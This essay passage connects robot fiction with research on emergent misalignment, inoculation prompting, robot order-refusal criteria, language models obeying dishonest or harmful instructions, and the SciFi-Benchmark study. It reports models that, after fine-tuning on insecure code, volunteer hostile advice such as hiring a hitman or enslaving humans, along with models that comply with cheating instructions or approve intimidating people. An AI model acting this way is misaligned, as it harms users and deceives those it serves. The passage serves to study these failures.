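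Another late Asimov robot, in "Christmas Without Rodney" (1988), puts up with his owner's bratty grandson for several days. io9 reports that Rodney later admits to moments of imagining life without the Three Laws. The admission unnerves his owner, though the boy is unharmed. In the terms Slocombe and Dennis used for Murderbot's governor module, Rodney's Laws let him conceive of harm and stop him only from doing it. On io9's reading, Cal's Laws interfere earlier, when he tries to invent a victim. To write crime fiction, he would need Laws that let him imagine harm, as Rodney's do.

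### Playing a villain and training on one

We can test part of this on present-day AI. A language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. It predicts using billions of numbers called weights, which its developers set by training it on a huge amount of writing. Writing a murderer's monologue for a user doesn't change those weights. The monologue can influence the rest of that conversation, because the model is continuing the same text, but it can't affect the next user's conversation unless someone saves it and supplies it again, or uses it for training.

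Training does change a model's weights. Developers often train a finished model further on a smaller set of examples, which they call fine-tuning. Whether a model can perform cruelty without becoming inclined to it therefore depends largely on how fine-tuning on bad behaviour changes it.

### Six thousand pieces of insecure code

*Emergent Misalignment* (Betley et al., 2025) reported that a model trained to do one narrow kind of harm began to behave badly in general. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke et al., 2026), published in *Nature*, reported further experiments.

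Researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for ordinary programming help and the reply is code with a security hole. In one, the user wants a function that copies a file, and the code also gives everyone on the computer permission to change the copy. The reply never mentions the problem.

The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80 per cent of the time on new tasks, as the researchers expected. They did not expect its answers to questions unrelated to programming. It suggested expired medicines that might make a bored user woozy, suggested a hitman to a user fed up with her husband, and wrote that AIs should enslave humans. On a set of selected questions, 20 per cent of its answers were misaligned, meaning roughly malicious or hostile to people, compared with none from the original GPT-4o. The rate was about 50 per cent for the newer GPT-4.1 and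 close to zero for weaker models.

Material other than code can also have this effect. Other researchers got misaligned answers up to 40 per cent of the time after training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous tips for extreme sports. Betley and colleagues got misaligned answers by training on lists of numbers. They told a model to be "evil and misaligned", had it continue number sequences, and then deleted the instruction. The sequences often contained numbers with unpleasant associations, such as 666 and 911. A model trained on them gave misaligned answers, particularly to questions in a similar format to the training examples. Models trained on numbers from an ordinary assistant gave almost none.

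The *Nature* paper compares models fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests with models trained on insecure code. The first group obeyed harmful requests but did not become broadly hostile. The models trained on insecure code usually refused explicitly harmful requests, yet volunteered malicious advice to people who had not asked for it. Stories tend to treat these two faults as one, because a robot that will hurt people on command seems close to wanting to hurt them. In these models, at least, either fault could appear without the other.

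Betley and colleagues describe the second kind of model's bad behaviour as diffuse and not aimed at any goal, quite unlike Cal's. Most of GPT-4o's answers were still acceptable. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, call the spread broad but uneven, since some questions bring out far more bad answers than others. They could partly predict which questions would do so from the model's internal activity before the fine-tuning, so the unevenness seems to depend on what the model was already like. None of the training schedules they tried taught the narrow task equally well with clearly less spread.

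### When somebody asks for the bad code

Betley and colleagues repeated the training with the same insecure code but changed the requests so that the user explicitly asked for security holes, for example to teach a class about them. The resulting models did not show similar misalignment. Because the training replies were identical, the difference had to come from the requests. The researchers suggest that what carries over to a model's other behavior depends on the assistant's apparent intention in the examples.

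This is like the difference between a locksmith who shows his apprentices a bad lock and one who secretly fits it to a customer's door. Strawson made a similar point about resentment, but the experiment could come out this way even if the model has no attitudes. The model learned from human writing, in which people who secretly sabotage others are usually malicious in other ways too, while teachers who show their pupils a faulty lock are mostly harmless.

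Two groups have turned this finding into a method called inoculation prompting, and both published papers under that title in October 2025. They train the model on examples that include an instruction to show the bad behaviour, then leave the instruction out when people use the model.

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, first show the effect with a harmless example. They trained GPT-4.1 on maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. Normally the model picks up both habits. When every training example began with "You always speak in Spanish", the model learned to use capitals but kept answering in English.

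They then tried three kinds of training data that cause broad misalignment: insecure code, examples of cheating on tasks, and replies expressing unpopular tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. Although these tastes are harmless, models trained on the replies also gave misaligned answers. In all three cases, adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training examples greatly reduced the misalignment. The models still learned the narrow habit in their training data. For example, the one trained on insecure code still wrote insecure code.

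Tan and colleagues explain this in terms of surprise. Fine-tuning adjusts the weights to make each example reply more probable given its prompt. Formally, it reduces −log *p*(reply | prompt), which is large when the reply is unexpected and near zero when the model would have given it anyway. A spiteful reply from a helpful assistant is unexpected, and one way to make it less so is to shift the model towards spite in general. If the prompt already describes the assistant as evil, the reply is less surprising, so fine-tuning pushes the model less strongly towards general spite.

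Other results fit this account. An instruction works only if it describes the behaviour. One that mentioned subtle errors in code reduced the misalignment, but a nearly identical placebo that left out any mention of errors did not. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) also found in *Inoculation Prompting* that the better an instruction brought out a bad behaviour before training, the better it tended to prevent that behaviour afterwards, with correlations from 0.57 to 0.90.

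One of the four settings that Wichers and colleagues tested involves something like real cruelty. They collected 24,000 posts and replies from a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds, choosing replies that were both persuasive and abusive. They then trained a small model to write such replies, adding a request for a mean or harassing response to some versions of the training data. Four of the five requests produced a less abusive model than the comparison method, which left the training data unchanged and only asked for good behaviour after training. "Write a very mean and disrespectful response" worked better than the milder "Write a harassing response". The fifth, which asked for a reply that would trigger a moderation system, did not work.

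Small changes in wording can weaken the method. In a test meant to stop a model from flattering users by agreeing with their wrong sums, an instruction to *behave* as if the user's answer was correct worked, but one to *respond* as if it was correct worked much less well. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) found that its prompts often failed to bring out the bad behaviour they described, possibly because the untrained model was refusing a harmful request. If the method depends on making bad replies less surprising to the model, a well-behaved model may be hard to protect this way, since a cruel reply would still be surprising even when requested.

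### Cruel only when asked

Inoculation may teach the model that cruelty is appropriate only when somebody requests it. That is a great improvement on a model that insults everybody, but an obedient robot controlled by a bully would behave the same way.

Tan and colleagues have some evidence of this. Several instructions could still bring out broad misalignment in their inoculated models, including "You write insecure code", which does not ask for malice and had not appeared in the training. They call the result mysterious. It suggests that the training had tied the bad behaviour to certain contexts without removing it. They found the same pattern in models trained on insecure code with an educational purpose, a case that had looked harmless.

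Still, the inoculated models were not significantly worse than the others on general tests of alignment. And in one respect, a novelist needs a model that is cruel only on request, because she may want a menacing monologue for a murderer but doesn't want menace in the model's answers to unrelated questions.

If Northrop had trained Cal on murder stories, these experiments would give him some reason for optimism. A story that is requested and openly fictional is more like the requested insecure code than the insecure code provided in secret. But this is an extrapolation, because none of these groups trained a model on crime fiction. They also used supervised fine-tuning, in which the model copies given examples. Cal learns by trying, showing Northrop the result and trying again, which is closer to reinforcement learning. Wichers and colleagues leave reinforcement learning to later work.

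### Reasons for a robot to say no

A model that is cruel only on request is safe if it can tell which requests to refuse. Roboticists worked on this problem before language models were any good. In 2015 Gordon Briggs and Matthias Scheutz proposed that a robot should accept an order only after checking five things:

1. **Knowledge.** Does it know how to do the task?
2. **Capacity.** Is it physically able to do it?
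3. **Priority and timing.** Can it do the task now, given its other goals?
4. **Social role.** Does its relationship to the speaker oblige it to obey?
5. **Permissibility.** Would the task break a rule that the robot has to follow?

Asimov's Second Law has no equivalent of the fourth condition. In Andrew's place, a robot built on Briggs and Scheutz's plan could have answered that the two men on the road were strangers. But the fourth condition doesn't help when the robot's owner gives the cruel order, so whether the robot refuses then depends on the fifth.

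In one demonstration, a man tells a small robot standing on a table to walk forward. It refuses because it would fall off the edge. He promises to catch it, and it walks. Accepting such a promise is sensible between people who trust each other, but the poisoner in *The Naked Sun* used the same kind of reassurance to get a robot to mix his poison.

An article in The Conversation by a robotics researcher describes a general rule that one laboratory built into its robot. The robot is *allowed* to refuse an order that could possibly lead to harm. Asimov's First Law is stricter, since it forbids the robot to obey such an order. Permission to refuse lets the robot use judgement, which it needs because almost any action could possibly cause harm. However, a robot that carries out a harmful order has not broken the laboratory's rule.

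The article's examples show how much a robot has to know before such a rule is useful. In one, someone tells a kitchen robot to pick up a knife and walk forward while a cook is standing in front of it. Neither action is dangerous alone. In another, a child pretends to play catch and ducks so that the robot throws the ball through an open window. The robot would have to consider the child's intentions, and the article acknowledges that its programs were far from able to do this.

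Language models have much more of this background knowledge, and a modern one would presumably recognize the problem with the knife, but it might not refuse.

### Dishonest and dangerous instructions

Nils Köbis and colleagues tested obedience to dishonest instructions in experiments published in *Nature* in 2025. In the basic task, participants rolled a die and reported the number, earning more money for higher numbers. When people reported their own rolls, about 95 per cent were honest. Others had a machine report for them, and their honesty depended heavily on how they instructed it. When they only had to set a goal somewhere between accuracy and profit, which let them cheat without telling the machine to lie, fewer than one in five kept to honest reporting.

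This resembles Josh's "stop her" in *Companion*. The person giving the order wants a bad result and words the order to avoid explicitly asking for it. Machines that work out the details themselves make this easy, and the more capable they are, the vaguer the order can be.

In later experiments, people wrote their instructions in plain language, and either another person or a language model carried them out. When the instructions called for outright cheating, the models usually complied. Fewer than half of the human agents did, even though obeying would have been easy. Warnings against dishonesty made the models comply less, but usually did not stop them altogether. Warnings specific to the task worked best.

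Misreporting a die roll is a mild offence with no visible victim, so these results are weak evidence of how the same models would have responded to an order to injure someone. Andrew Hundt and colleagues tested more serious harms in a 2025 study of language models as robot controllers. They asked several models whether it was acceptable for a robot to do various tasks, and every model approved at least some seriously harmful ones. All of them accepted an instruction to take away a person's mobility aid, such as a wheelchair or cane, and one rated it acceptable for a robot to brandish a kitchen knife to intimidate office workers.

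That last task is a cruel order in the same sense as George Martin's bluff, because the robot is to frighten people without touching them. Andrew's excuse does not apply to the model, since the word "intimidate" made the knife's purpose clear. But the model was only answering a question in writing, and no robot moved. The wording of such questions can also change the answer considerably. Both studies used models that are now several generations old, so their rates should not be taken as rates for 2026 models.

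### Science fiction as an examination

Sermanet, Majumdar and Sindhwani (2025), in *SciFi-Benchmark*, used science fiction stories to test whether a current model would choose better than the machines in them. The fictional machines' decisions agreed with human judgement 21.2 per cent of the time, while a Gemini model's judgements agreed 79.4 per cent of the time. When the model was given a written set of rules to follow, its agreement rose to 95.8 per cent.

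These figures come from a language model's recall of the stories, not from the researchers' reading of them. The researchers asked the model to list works in which a robot or AI makes an ethical or unethical decision, and it listed 824, including 95 scientific books. The model then recalled the important moments in each, described the situation and what the machine did, and generated some better and worse alternatives. This produced 9,056 questions with 53,384 possible answers.

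The model sometimes got plots wrong, as the researchers acknowledge. In *The Terminator*, the military computer Skynet attacks humanity because it sees people as a threat to itself, but in the model's version Skynet wants to preserve life on the planet. Sermanet and colleagues argue that such errors do not matter for their purpose, because an invented dilemma can be as good a test as a real one. That is reasonable for testing a model, but the errors weaken any claim about science fiction, because a decision Skynet makes for an invented reason is poor evidence of what the film shows.

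The percentages also come from far fewer than 824 works. Three human raters labelled the answers to 51 questions drawn from six works: *2001*, *R.U.R.*, "Runaround", *The Terminator*, *WALL-E* and *Superintelligence*, a non-fiction book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The main results use only the 189 answers, out of 264, on which all three raters agreed, which probably leaves out the hardest ones. The 21.2 per cent must rest on even fewer answers, since each question has at most one that describes what the fictional machine actually did.

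Some of the results are below. All rows except the first are from Gemini 1.5 Pro. The second column shows results after the researchers gave the model an adversarial instruction meant to corrupt its judgement.

| | Normal agreement | Under an adversarial instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions in the fiction | 21.2% | (the same) |
| Model with no added rules | 79.4% | 23.3% |
| "Do what is best for humanity" | 91.0% | 44.4% |
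| Asimov's Three Laws | 91.0% | 70.9% |
| Three Laws, amended once by a model | 95.8% | 45.0% |
| 128 generated rules, amended ten times | 91.5% | 92.3% |

The rise from 79.4 to 95.8 per cent may not be due to the rules alone, because the question also changed. The model had to say whether an answer was desirable when it had no rules, and whether the answer violated the rules when it had them, which is usually easier. Sermanet and colleagues point this out. The sets of rules differed little in normal use. The unamended Three Laws and a single sentence about humanity did equally well, about nine answers short of the best score.

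The second column is more informative. A short rule depends on how the model interprets "best" or "harm", so it fails when something has corrupted that interpretation. A long list of specific prohibitions leaves less to interpret. Ransom's trick with the Doctor would have been harder if the Doctor's ethics had been spread over 128 rules, though Ransom could presumably have deleted those as well. The longest list runs to more than 300,000 characters, too long for anyone to check easily. The amended Three Laws did best in normal use but much worse than Asimov's original when the instruction was adversarial.

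Some of the rules would also have surprising results if applied to the stories. The rule that the model derived from *R.U.R.* forbade starting violence except in immediate self-defence. The amending process closed a loophole in this rule by forbidding self-defence that poses any risk to a human. The amended rule would have barred Iris from fighting off Sergey.

The researchers also had a model tag the reasons for bad decisions in 13,058 moments from 783 works. The most common tag was misinterpreting directives, at 14.8 per cent, followed closely by utilitarian calculation. None of the ten most common tags describes a machine that understands a harmful order and obeys it. Such machines may be rare in science fiction, or the model may have tagged machines like the *Justice of Toren* as "conflicting goals". Either way, a test built from those moments will mostly measure whether a machine can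 work out what people mean.

Bostrom imagined a machine that has orders to make paperclips and turns everything into paperclips, people included. Because Gemini rejected that course, Sermanet and colleagues suggest that a broadly capable AI would have too much common sense to make such a mistake. This answers the worry that a machine would misunderstand its orders. But Bostrom argues that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal, so his machine might know exactly what people meant and make paperclips anyway.

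A model that marks an answer as undesirable can recognise bad behaviour but may still produce it. GPT-4o never gave a misaligned answer to the test questions until Betley and colleagues trained it on 6,000 examples of insecure code. None of those examples taught it that hiring a hitman was good advice, and it could presumably still recognise that as bad advice.
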